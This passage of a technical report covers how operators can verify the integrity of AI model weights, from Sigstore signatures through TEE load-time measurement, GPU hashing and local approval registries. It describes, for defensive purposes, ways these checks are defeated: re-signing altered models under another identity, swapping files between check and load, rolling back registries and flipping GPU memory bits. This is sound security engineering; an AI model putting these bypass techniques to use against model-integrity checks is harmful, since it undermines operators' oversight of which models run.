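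A verifier can still check the signature years later, because the log entry's timestamp shows whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. The signer has no key to guard between releases. However, anyone who gets into the signer's account or changes the workflow can obtain a certificate in the signer's name. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF working group, said in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the group recommends Sigstore but supports the older methods because many organisations haven't adopted it yet.

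### What the public log adds

Rekor is an append-only log, which means its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed. It is built on a Merkle tree, so a short proof can show that an entry is in the log. The signing tool checks this proof automatically when someone verifies a model signed with Sigstore.

The proof helps people detect misuse of their signing identity. Someone who steals an ordinary private key can sign a malicious model and send it to a single victim, and the key's owner may never find out. With Sigstore, a bundle without a log entry fails verification, so the thief has to leave a public record under the stolen identity, where its owner can find it.

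The log accepts a rogue insider's signature like any other, and customers' checks succeed until somebody notices the entry and warns them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in claiming that monitoring the log means such an insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company".

Only the publisher is in a good position to notice an unauthorised release, since an outsider can't tell it from a genuine one. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, which documents an early version of the tool, therefore asks signers to watch the log for their own identity, and mentions an automatic monitor that Sigstore was developing. An operator that signs its own converted models has the same duty. Before relying on another publisher's signatures, the operator should ask whether anyone there watches the log and how they would raise an alarm.

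In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a software package for computer vision. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first malicious releases had valid attestations because they came from the project's own release workflow. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, without attestations. Software that required attestations would have rejected the later batch but accepted the first, whose attestations only helped investigators work out what had happened.

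### One verification, and how it fails

IBM signs models in its open Granite family through Sigstore. To check one, the operator gives the verification tool the model's folder, the signature file and the expected signer. IBM identifies the signer by the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login provider. The provider matters because the address's reliability depends on how well the provider checked who was logging in.

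The tool reads the signer's identity from the certificate in the bundle and compares it with the expected one. It then checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature over the statement. Finally, it hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The model passes if the signer is the expected one and the two lists of hashes match completely.

Suppose someone with write access to the folder edits tokenizer.json to swap two words in the model's output. The file's digest no longer matches its entry in the manifest, and verification fails. A more careful attacker also replaces that entry with the new digest. The files now match the manifest, but the signature doesn't, because IBM signed a statement containing the original digest.

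Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat's demonstration signs a small Granite model, verifies it successfully, and then deletes config.json. The second check fails with the message "Signature mismatch", which is misleading because the signature is intact and only the folder has changed. A later version of the tool gives the specific cause.

An extra file also makes verification fail, unless the operator has told the tool to accept it. Sigstore's *Releases*, the project's list of changes, describes an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for people who keep notes or logs beside a model, but a production server shouldn't use it, because it would let an added script through. IBM's instructions exclude only two paths, both holding version-control data, which is safe as long as the loader never reads them.

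The attacker's remaining option is to sign the altered model. They log in to Sigstore with their own account, produce a new bundle and replace IBM's with it. Every digest matches the manifest, the signature and certificate are valid, and the log holds a proper entry. Only the name on the certificate is wrong. If the operator's script accepts any valid signature, or reads the expected signer from the bundle it is checking, the altered model passes.

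The most common mistake in checking signatures is accepting a valid signature without confirming that it belongs to the model's publisher. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user downloads IBM's model from Hugging Face, signs it with a personal login and verifies it against that same login. The tool reports "Verification succeeded", although IBM had no part in that signature. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their edited model just as easily. Maruseac mentions that several accounts upload Llama models to Hugging Face, including Meta and security researchers proving that a familiar name isn't enough.

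The operator therefore has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the page that offers the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both the certificate and the models. It would be safer to fetch the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep a copy for later checks.

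Kliukovkin warns that checking only the signer's identity means accepting anything the signer has ever signed, including old versions and unrelated models. NVIDIA's catalogue contains both the small model DashCamNet and a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 under NVIDIA's signature, so a server that checked only for a valid NVIDIA signature would accept either in place of the other. The operator's rule should also specify the model and version. Revocation covers the withdrawal of versions that the publisher signed in good faith.

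An attacker who can't forge a model's signature can still delete it. Kliukovkin's proposed check for KServe, a widely used program for serving models, therefore stops a model from starting if its signature is missing, not only if it is invalid.

The operator can verify each of the five releases once, on a well-protected machine, and enter the five root digests in the registry, rather than repeat all of this on 10,000 servers. The servers then need no access to Sigstore, but they still have to hash what they download. Kliukovkin measured how much time this adds for 140 GB of data on a cloud machine with a fairly slow disk. Hashing during the 37-minute download added less than 0.1%, while hashing afterwards in a separate pass added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Over the fleet's 50,000 copies, that separate pass would take roughly 16,500 server-hours on similar disks.

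### Which models carry signatures

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. It signs just before publication. CoSAI prefers that publishers sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Maruseac mentions a related case in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

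IBM's model signing was still experimental in April 2026, and the company warned that changes might break existing checks. In July 2026, Maruseac described an integration with Kaggle, Google's data science platform, in which the upload software signs each model and Kaggle's systems verify the signature. A hub that verifies signatures can show a badge on the model's page for users who trust the hub, and others can verify the signature themselves.

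Few tools check signatures when a model is about to run. Kliukovkin describes this step as still manual on the serving side. One exception is an add-on for Kubernetes, the standard software for managing clusters of servers, which verifies OMS signatures on specified models. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and other frameworks will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification, and that tools such as Ollama, which download models in the background, will check signatures too.

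Nobody appears to have counted how many open-weight models are unsigned today. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) says that many of its repositories offer only limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. The nearest figure is older and concerns a different kind of signature, on individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't reveal its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of which signatures were valid.

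Quantised copies usually come from someone other than the original's signer, so a careful operator would want to repeat the conversion and compare digests. To test how often that is possible, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 with usable files recorded the full software environment that produced its file, so nobody could repeat the conversion from the published information alone.

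The researchers could repeat some of the conversions once they had worked out two undisclosed details. One was a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. The other, needed for some models, was the exact precision chosen for each part of the model. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files from four repositories bit for bit on ordinary Intel-type processors, and five on Arm processors. They also found that one compiler setting gave the same output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

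For five models, the operator can avoid the problem by converting the signed originals itself and signing the results under its own identity. OMS may later make it easier to rely on other people's conversions. Version 2 is meant to hold many claims about a model in one file, including the claim that model B is a quantised version of model A. The format is still under discussion, and Maruseac notes that in one draft, which puts each claim on its own line, somebody could delete a line.

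### Changes after the check

A successful verification covers the files only as they were when the tool read them. In Kliukovkin's design, the check runs once, when a server fetches the model. The files then sit in a folder that other programs on the server may be able to reach. One of those programs, or an administrator, could alter the weights before the model loads. If the serving program crashes and restarts, it reads the files again without another check.

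Checking earlier makes the gap longer. Some systems check the model's name and signature before assigning the job to a server, and download the files afterwards. If the name can be pointed at different files, as names on model hubs can, the server may receive files that nobody checked. Kliukovkin concludes that only a component that handles the downloaded bytes can close this gap.

CoSAI advises verifying a model immediately after download and again just before loading it from disk into memory. The second check shortens the time between verification and use, but it still relies on the server's own software, which an insider with administrator access can replace.

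## Measuring the model in hardware as it is loaded

A model check must run where an administrator can't alter it, and a remote customer must be able to confirm that it ran. A trusted execution environment (TEE) appears to meet both requirements, but its usual measurement doesn't include the model.

### Measurement at launch and at load

When a server starts a protected virtual machine, the hardware records a measurement of the machine's initial state, including the operating system's kernel and its startup settings. This measurement does not cover the 140 GB of weights, because the serving program reads them from disk later. As Tinfoil explains, this kind of attestation proves which software started, but not what data it read afterwards.

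Tinfoil preferred to keep the weights out of the image that the machine starts from, because most of the software in that image is the same for every model. Including the weights would let the launch measurement cover them, but each of the five models would then need its own complete image, and a security fix to the serving software would mean rebuilding all five.

The operator could also measure the weights at load time. Intel's TDX, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines, has registers for measurements made after launch. Software can't set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only submit a digest d, and the hardware replaces the register's value r with

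r′ = H(r ‖ d),

where ‖ joins two values end to end. Nobody can feasibly find a different series of digests that leads to the same final value, so later attestations commit the machine to everything the software submitted. They don't prove that the software submitted the truth. A verifier still has to check, from the launch measurement, that the loading program is one that really hashes the weights before running them.

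Tinfoil's Modelwrap avoids a separate load-time measurement. It fixes the model's digest at launch and makes the machine unable to read any other weights.

### How Modelwrap ties the weights to the launch measurement

Modelwrap starts from the 32-byte root of the model's hash tree and uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks disk reads against such a tree. Loading a model takes five steps.

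1. Commit. The server passes the root to the kernel on the kernel command line, a line of settings that the kernel receives when it starts.
2. Measure. The hardware includes the command line in the launch measurement. If someone changes one character of the root, the measurement changes too.
3. Request. The serving program starts and asks for the weights as it would on any other machine.
4. Check. For every block that comes from the disk, dm-verity computes the hash and follows the tree up to the root.
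5. Deliver or refuse. If the hashes match, the serving program gets the block. If they don't, it gets an input/output error, and the altered data never reaches it.

The signed attestation covers both the root on the command line and the kernel code that enforces it. The verifier needs to recognise both, because the root has no effect if the kernel can ignore it. When the verifier recognises both, a measurement taken before the weights load still limits which weights the machine can load later.

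The serving program needs no changes because the kernel does the checking. Android phones have used this mechanism to protect their system software since 2013, so it is well tested.

A customer can recompute the root of a public model and compare it with the one in the attestation. The customer can't do this for a private model, but an unchanged root shows that the provider hasn't switched models. A model's owner can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to a machine with the right attestation, which keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil.

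Tinfoil considered signature checks too weak for this purpose. It assumes that the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a server, may be malicious and change the disk after a signature check has passed. With dm-verity, such a change only makes the read fail.

Modelwrap's hash tree takes up an extra 0.8% of storage, and checking the model against it slows loading. In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, loading from a fast drive took about 80% longer when nothing was cached in memory and every block had to be read from the disk and checked. If a drive delivers 7 GB a second, a 140 GB model takes 20 seconds to load without the checks and about 36 seconds with them. Loading all 50,000 copies in the fleet once would take about 220 extra server-hours. Tinfoil expected to recover part of this time with Linux 6.19, which speeds up such reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in the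 accelerator's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and the model runs at full speed.

Each of the operator's servers holds five models. If one virtual machine's command line listed all five roots, the attestation would prove that the machine could load only those models, but not which one answered a particular request. A customer who needs to know that would have to use a virtual machine dedicated to one model, or the operator would have to add a load-time measurement.

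### Hashing on the processor or on the GPU

Modelwrap hashes the weights on the server's main processor, which is the simplest place to do it, but the time depends heavily on the hash function and the software. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model that takes up 8,623 MB in its tests. At that rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, which describes a framework from Intel Labs, estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out at 50 to 100 seconds for 140 GB. Elsewhere the same paper gives "several minutes" for 100 GB, which doesn't quite agree with that estimate.

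Running the hash inside a TEE protects it from the administrator. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, did this in a TDX virtual machine with 32 virtual processors and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. Their software computes one SHA-256 digest of the weights at startup and reuses it for every request. Computing the digest took 58 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 65 seconds for a 9-billion-parameter one. If those models used 16 bits per weight, hashing 140 GB at the same rate would take eight or nine minutes. The TEE probably isn't the main reason for the delay, because Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model inside a TEE adds less than 7% overhead. Their software is a proof of concept, and faster hashing code might shorten the delay considerably.

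The alternative is to hash the weights on the graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of accelerator, after they have arrived in its memory. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to do this. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes. The threads then hash the results in pairs, halving the number of hashes at each step until one remains. An ordinary SHA-256 calculation can't use this parallelism, because each step needs the result of the step before.

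Measuring a model is harder because the software scatters its layers across GPU memory. Sentry can copy them into one continuous area before hashing, but this doubles the memory the model needs. It can instead hash each layer separately, or use a lookup table to find the pieces and hash them where they are. Hashing in place was the fastest method in most tests and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. At the same proportion, a 140 GB model would need about 0.9 GB.

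Gan and Ghodsi compared an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, with a 64-core AMD processor running Sigstore's usual hashing method. Hashing in place on the GPU was 11 to 269 times faster. The largest gain came with GPT2-XL and the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, which modern processors speed up with special instructions, the gain was at most 30-fold on the A6000 and 52-fold on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

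These ratios overstate the GPU's advantage over a well-designed processor program. The processor hashed each model in sequence, which leaves most of its 64 cores idle, while the GPU hashed it as a tree. A processor could also divide a tree among its cores. The comparison is fair for people who use Sigstore's standard method today, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the GPU from that of the tree.

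If the 26 seconds for GPT2-XL was the SHA3 time, Sentry hashes about 89 GB a second, and a 140 GB model would take about 1.6 seconds. With SHA-256, hashing the model at thirty times the processor speed implied by Intel's estimate would take two or three seconds. Both times assume that the weights are already in GPU memory and that the speed holds for models 16 times larger than any tested. Reading the weights from disk would take far longer than hashing them.

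Sentry's digest covers the weights in memory, not the files they came from. Repackaging the weights therefore doesn't change the digest, but the model's other files need separate checks. If a serving program merges or converts weights while loading them, the digest will change, so whoever computes the reference value has to prepare the weights in the same way.

Hashing on the GPU lets a server keep using NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can move data from storage to the GPU without passing through the main processor. Hashing on the main processor requires the data to go through it first. Gan and Ghodsi tested GPUDirect only in a compatibility mode that still uses the processor's memory, so they didn't measure its full benefit.

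Sentry assumes that the user's machine is secure. The main processor tells the GPU what to run, so an administrator could skip the hash and report the expected value. Gan and Ghodsi suggest combining Sentry with a TEE on the GPU. Intel's GPU framework has the same aim, and its SHA-256 and SHA-384 code can run on GPUs from several makers. It would use TDX Connect, an extension of TDX that sets up a secure channel to the accelerator, to put the hash and the model in one protected area. At publication, Intel listed the GPU hashing as available, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification still depended on TDX Connect.

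Intel's speed claims need caution too. Intel claims that GPU hashing cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which is consistent with Sentry's results. It also claims that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is more than 1,000 GB a second and over ten times the rate estimated for Sentry. According to the paper, high-end GPUs can read up to 3,000 GB a second from their own memory, but they can receive only 32 GB a second over PCIe 5.0, their connection to the rest of the server. At that speed, moving 140 GB takes at least 4.4 seconds, however quickly the GPU hashes it.

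### Accelerators that don't trust the host

An accelerator can also have its own root of trust, a security engine that has its own key and doesn't depend on the server's main processor. The host then only carries encrypted data, which it can't read and can't change without being detected.

Engineers from Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chipmaker, described such a design in 2023. Their IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) add a root of trust to Graphcore's accelerator, along with encryption engines that keep up with its PCIe connection. Code, weights and data stay encrypted outside the chip. The engineers built experimental support into Graphcore's GC200 chip and measured a slowdown of less than 5% when training standard models.

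ITX attests the device and the job it has been set up to run. It protects the weights with authenticated encryption, which attaches a check value to the encrypted data so that the chip can detect any change. A valid check value shows that the weights came from someone who held the key. This works well when the model's owner prepares the encrypted copy, but a customer can't learn from it alone which model the owner encrypted. To compare the model with a registry, an operator still needs a digest of the weights in the signed statement.

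GuardAIn, a 2025 design by researchers at Huawei, comes closer to providing this. It protects models on a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator made for AI, and also treats the host as untrusted. It attests the device and also each task, which includes the model's parameters and the compiled operations that the NPU will run. Attesting the task is more useful for the operator's purpose than attesting the device. The researchers tested GuardAIn with Llama 2 and Llama 3 without changing the AI software.

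In confidential mode, NVIDIA's H100 attests its own identity and firmware but relies on a TEE on the main processor to load and measure the model. The H100's certificate therefore doesn't cover the weights, and the verifier needs attestations from both chips.

| Where the hash runs | Who could falsify the result | Estimated time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor, no TEE | Anyone with administrator access | 50 seconds to 7 minutes |
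| Main processor, in a TEE, whole model at once | Someone who breaks the TEE | 8 to 9 minutes in Duddu and He's set-up |
| Main processor, in a TEE, at every read | Someone who breaks the TEE | About 16 seconds added, with a 7 GB/s drive |
| GPU, under the host's control | Anyone with administrator access | 1.6 to 3 seconds after loading |
| The accelerator's own security engine | Someone who breaks the chip or its firmware | At least 4.4 seconds over PCIe 5.0, including the transfer |

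For existing servers, checking every read inside a TEE is probably the best choice. It needs no special accelerator and spreads the hashing over a load that has to happen anyway. A security engine on the accelerator would leave less to trust, but it would have to hash data as fast as the connection delivers it. An engine designed to check a few megabytes of firmware could take many minutes to hash 140 GB.

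### One identifier for a model on several chips

A 140 GB model doesn't fit into the 94 GB of memory on the H100 that Duddu and He used, so a server has to divide it among several chips. With eight chips, each holds about 17.5 GB and can hash only that part. In Intel's framework, all the GPUs hash their parts at the same time and the server joins the results in a tree:

R = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ d₈),

where dᵢ is the digest from chip i and R is the identifier of the whole model. (A real tree would join the digests in stages.) Each chip has less to hash, so the measurement also takes about an eighth of the time.

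However, R depends on how the server divided the model. The same weights on four chips would give a different value, so the registry would need an entry for every arrangement. The operator can avoid this by dividing the model into fixed pieces in advance, for example 64 pieces of about 2.2 GB. Each chip hashes the pieces it holds, and the tree joins the 64 digests in the same order no matter which chip produced them. Serving programs often cut individual layers and spread the parts across chips, so the boundaries of the pieces have to match those cuts.

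Sentry includes another kind of hash that could help here, called a lattice hash. It adds the digests of the blocks instead of hashing them together:

L = h(1 ‖ M₁) + h(2 ‖ M₂) + … + h(k ‖ Mₖ) mod q,

where Mᵢ is block i of the model, h is an ordinary hash function, and q keeps the numbers to a fixed length. Each block's number is part of its hash, so nobody can swap two blocks unnoticed. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, each chip can add up its own blocks and the server can add the eight totals. The result is the same for any division that keeps the blocks whole. Gan and Ghodsi used this property to combine layers as soon as each was ready, and for datasets that arrive in random order.

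An operator shouldn't adopt Sentry's version unchanged, because its lattice digests are only 64 bytes long, while the Facebook design it is based on uses 2,048 bytes. Sums need the extra length because an attacker can search for several altered blocks whose changes cancel out, which is much easier than finding two files with the same SHA-256 digest. The fixed tree is safer, and a list of 64 digests also takes only 2,048 bytes.

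A trusted party also has to combine the digests. A TEE on the main processor can do this and include R in its attestation. Alternatively, each chip can sign its own digest, which lets the verifier combine them without trusting the host, but the signatures alone don't show that the chips are working together. A host could replace the signed digest from a chip with altered weights with one from a chip in another server that holds the genuine piece. Each signed statement therefore needs to identify the chip and the piece it holds, and the verifier needs evidence that the chips are working together.

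### What the signed measurement contains

A signed measurement of a model needs at least four parts.

| Part | What it shows | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce, a random number from the verifier | The machine signed the statement after the verifier asked | The host could replay an old statement |
| Model digest | Which model the machine measured | A genuine machine could run any model |
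| Firmware and software measurement | Which code computed the digest | Altered code could report the expected digest |
| Signature and certificates | A genuine chip made the statement | Anyone could write a false one |

Duddu and He write the model measurement as

σ = Sign(H(weights), nonce),

with a signing key that the hardware protects. The verifier checks the certificates through Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services. All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip.

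A server could load several models and answer with the cheapest, so a customer may also want to know which model produced a given answer. To tie each answer to one model, Duddu and He's system also signs a hash that combines the model measurement with the hidden instructions, the customer's input and the answer.

Signing every answer with the chip's own key would be slow, so the software creates a second key inside the TEE. The hardware attests that key once, and the software then uses it to sign the individual statements. In one of Duddu and He's three applications, this reduced the time for measuring and signing from around 0.1% of the total computation to between 0.003% and 0.005%. The shorter time makes it practical to give customers a signed statement with every answer.

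The nonce proves only that the signature is new. Duddu and He's system hashes the weights once at startup, so a statement signed today may contain a digest from last month. Including the time of the measurement would help the verifier decide whether it is recent enough.

### The gap between check and use

An attacker who can't get an altered model past the hash check can try to alter the model after the check but before it runs. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The gap may last weeks if a server checks its files once and rereads them at each restart, or a fraction of a second if a program opens a file once to check it and again to load it.

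Intel's GPU framework is meant to close this gap, but the sample code in the paper leaves it open. The sample loader reads the file and hashes it on the GPU, then reads the file again from disk to load the model. Someone who replaces the file between the two reads can therefore get an unchecked model loaded. Unless the user supplies the signers' keys, the sample also marks the model as verified without comparing its hash with an expected value. The code is an illustration of the design rather than a finished product, but an operator who copied it would have both problems.

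A similar problem affects models that are too large for one GPU's memory. The paper's method loads and hashes one part at a time, freeing the memory before loading the next. When the digest is complete, most of the hashed weights are no longer on the GPU. The server has to load them again, and the digest doesn't cover that second load. Dividing the model among several chips avoids this, because every part can stay in memory after its chip has hashed it.

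The remedy is to read the data into protected memory once, then hash and run that copy. Duddu and He do this for customers' inputs. If the data is too large for memory, they check it each time the program accesses it. Modelwrap applies the same rule to weights, since changing the disk after dm-verity has checked a block does not affect the copy already in memory.

The weights still have to travel from the main processor to the accelerator. Intel's paper lists several ways to tamper with them during this step, including interference on the PCIe connection and malicious devices that write directly to GPU memory. A confidential mode that encrypts the transfer and blocks outside access to the accelerator's memory protects against these attacks. Without it, an operator with a perfect record of what the processor read may still not know what the accelerator received.

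### Changes in accelerator memory after loading

A model may run for weeks after it loads, and during that time neither dm-verity nor the signed measurement detects changes to the copy in the accelerator's memory. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto showed with GPUHammer that an attacker can alter this copy without write access to it. A program running on the same GPU can disturb the memory chips enough to flip bits in another user's data. This effect, called Rowhammer, was already known in ordinary computer memory.

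The researchers produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. One flip in the right place reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. This sabotage is far cruder than the PoisonGPT edit. The researchers saw no flips on an A100, which uses a different kind of memory, but this doesn't prove that such chips are immune.

NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC can slow a model by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. It can't repair every combination of several flips, so the operator should also watch for an unusual number of corrected errors. Not sharing a GPU between customers helps even more, because the attacker's program has to run on the same chip as the model. The operator with 10,000 servers can easily avoid sharing if it runs only its own software on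 them.

Rehashing the weights periodically would catch changes that get past these protections. An example command in Intel's paper repeats the check every 30 seconds. At Sentry's estimated speed, each check of a 140 GB model would take 1.6 seconds, or about 5% of the running time. If eight GPUs each checked their own part, the check would take 0.2 seconds, or less than 1%. An hourly check would take up almost none of the running time, but an altered model could then give wrong answers for up to an hour.

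If a check fails, the server should stop the model and load a fresh copy from the verified disk. The operator also has to treat every answer since the last successful check as suspect, so the log should record the time of each check as well as the time of loading. Repeated checks can still miss an attacker who changes the weights and restores the originals before the next check. They are more likely to catch flipped bits, which normally stay wrong until something overwrites them.

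## Keeping a local registry of models already verified

If each of the operator's 10,000 servers needed the authority's approval before every load, an outage at the authority would stop them all from starting models. The local registry prevents this by storing the authority's earlier decisions near the accelerator. It is only useful if an attacker can't add an entry, restore an old one or make an expired one look current.

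### What an entry contains

An entry is the authority's signed decision about one model. For one of the operator's 140 GB models, it could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and hashing method | Root digest of the manifest, SHA-256 | The server couldn't tell which model the entry covers |
| Approver | The operator's model review team | Nobody could trace a bad approval to its source |
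| Use and device | Customer chat, H100 servers | A model approved for testing could serve customers |
| Policy version | 7 | The operator couldn't find the models approved under an outdated policy |
| Time of approval | 1 October 2026, 09:00 UTC | Investigators couldn't tell whether an approval came before or after a key theft |
| Expiry | A date set by the authority | An approval would last forever on a server that missed its withdrawal |
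| Authority's signature | 64 bytes | Anyone with write access could approve a model |

Another field records whether the decision was an approval or a refusal. Each entry takes about 200 bytes, so the entries for the five models take about 1 KB.

The approver decides that a model is acceptable, and the authority signs the decision with a key that the servers recognise. The device field can name a single server or a class of servers. Naming single servers stops someone from copying an entry to another machine, but the authority would have to sign 50,000 entries instead of five.

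The signature has to cover all the fields together, or an attacker could copy a later expiry date into a genuine entry. The authority and the server must also write the fields in the same form, because even an extra space would change the digest. *Model Weight Registry*, a post on the developers' site dev.to, recommends a standard form for this reason. The record it proposes includes the file's size, which helps catch incomplete downloads, but no expiry date. A record that only identifies a file doesn't need one, but an approval does because someone may withdraw it.

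### Looking up a model

After hashing a model, the server searches the registry for the identifier. It checks the signature on any entry it finds, then the use, the device and the expiry date.

| Result | What the server does | Query to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approval | Runs the model | None |
| Expired approval | Holds the model until the authority renews the approval | One |
| No entry | Holds the model until the authority decides | One |
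| Valid refusal | Rejects the model and logs the attempt | None |

The server treats an entry as missing if its signature is invalid or if it is for another use or device. It should still log these entries separately from missing ones, because they may be a sign of tampering.

Recording refusals means the server doesn't have to query the authority about the same rejected model at every restart. Linux keeps a similar list of rejected file hashes and revoked keys, according to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation. Refusals need signatures too, because otherwise an attacker could block a genuine model by adding a false refusal. They should also expire, since the authority may later approve a model that it refused only because it had no record of it.

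A valid entry lets the server skip the query, but the server still has to hash the bytes it is about to load to compute the identifier it looks up. Every load therefore takes as much hashing as the first. With a 7 GB/s drive and Modelwrap's checked reads, the hashing adds about 16 seconds per load, while a query would normally take well under a second. Thistle's *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* describes the same practice for devices outside data centres, where the company's software recomputes a model's SHA-256 digest and checks the signature every time the application starts.

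### Caching the hash as well

A server could avoid the 16 seconds by recording that a file's digest was approved and skipping the hash on later loads. This assumes that nobody has changed the file in storage since it was checked.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel, caches results in this way. It hashes programs, and other files if the operator wants, when software opens them. It can log the digests for an outside verifier or deny access to a file whose digest is wrong. To save time, it rehashes a file only if the file seems to have changed.

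IMA depends on the file system to signal changes, often through a version number that rises when a file changes. Without one, IMA used to hash each file once and miss every later change. A patch by the kernel developer Hauer made IMA treat a file as changed whenever it can't tell. A more recent fault can make IMA rehash files that haven't changed. Lawler (2026), in *[PATCH] ima*, reports that since version 6.13 of the kernel, the widely used file system XFS no longer supplies the version number as IMA expects. His test runs an unchanged program three times and fails if IMA records it more than once. On a model server, this fault could mean rehashing 140 GB unnecessarily, which is slow but safe.

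Timestamps are not yet a reliable substitute. In a reply to Lawler, Layton (2026) explains that on many file systems timestamps advance only about once per tick of the kernel's timer, typically every few milliseconds. Two changes in quick succession can therefore leave the same timestamp.

A malicious disk can change a file without signalling the change. In *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) modified a virtual disk to return the genuine file on the first read and an altered one afterwards. IMA hashed the genuine file, and Linux then ran the altered one. The attack works when the file doesn't stay in memory after hashing, either because it is too large or because other data displaces it. Both are likely on the operator's servers, since five models take up 700 GB.

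IMA also keeps a table of the digests it has already logged. In an example Kurinnoi posted to a kernel mailing list, a machine loads a vulnerable version of bash, then a patched one, then the vulnerable one again. IMA doesn't log the third load because the digest is already in the table, so the patched version still appears from the log to be in use. A model server should log every load, including repeats.

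The server can safely skip hashing the model again if the checked copy has stayed in protected memory, for example when only the serving program restarts. Otherwise it should check the data again while reading it. Modelwrap does this for models, which don't change. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) describes how to check reads from a disk that software keeps writing to, using a protected Merkle root that reflects the latest completed write.

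### Where to keep the registry

The operator can keep the registry in four places.

| Place | Capacity | Speed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected memory on the chip | Usually small, but 1 KB is enough here | Very fast | Flaws in the chip or its firmware |
| Sealed storage | As large as the disk | One disk read and decryption at startup | An attacker can delete it or restore an old copy |
| Signed file on the host | As large as the disk | One disk read and signature check at startup | As for sealed storage, and anyone with disk access can read it |
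| Service shared by a rack | As large as needed | One exchange over the local network per lookup | A fault or break-in affects the whole rack |

Speed hardly matters for the first three, because the server can read the whole list into protected memory at startup.

A device that runs a single model may not need a list. Android Verified Boot, which checks a phone's software when the phone starts, can keep the expected digest of one part of the storage in a protected area. The phone may set that digest once but can't change it while locked. This would also work for a camera with one built-in model, if the model rarely changes.

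Sealed storage is ordinary disk space holding data that the hardware has encrypted with a key tied to the chip. Another machine can't read the data, and any edit makes decryption fail. Linux uses this method to protect IMA's stored file hashes. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, releases a master key at startup, which unlocks the key that protects the hashes. According to the IMA documentation, the TPM typically releases the master key without checking a password or which software has started, so an altered kernel on the same machine could also obtain it. For a model registry, the hardware should release the key only to software with the expected measurement.

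If the 40 servers in each rack shared one registry, the operator would have 250 lists to update instead of 10,000. If a shared registry failed, though, 40 servers would lose their list, and if an attacker took it over, all 40 might run a tampered model. Forged approvals could be prevented if each server checked the authority's signature itself, but the registry could still give out old approvals.

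For this operator, a signed file on each host is probably the best choice. The authority's signature already prevents forgery, so sealing would mainly add secrecy. Neither signing nor sealing can show whether the file is the newest.

### When an attacker restores an old registry

In a rollback attack, someone replaces the current registry with an older copy. Suppose the authority withdraws a model on Monday and every server receives a new registry without it. If an administrator restores Sunday's copy on Tuesday, its signatures are still valid, so the withdrawn model passes the lookup unless its entry has expired. The administrator doesn't need to be able to read or edit the registry to do this.

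A TEE doesn't prevent the attack by itself. Chockler and Gotsman point out that it protects a program only while it runs, and someone can replace the stored data once the power is off. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a close parallel to the local registry. The TEE software SCONE can keep settings from a remote authority in a local file to avoid repeated queries. An attacker who restores an old copy of the whole disk also restores the old settings file, and can undo revocations of access.

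The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. The authority numbers each edition of the registry and includes the number, v, in what it signs. The server keeps the highest number it has accepted, c, in the counter and accepts a registry only if

v ≥ c.

It then raises c to v. Once a server has accepted edition 42, it rejects edition 41 even though the signature is genuine.

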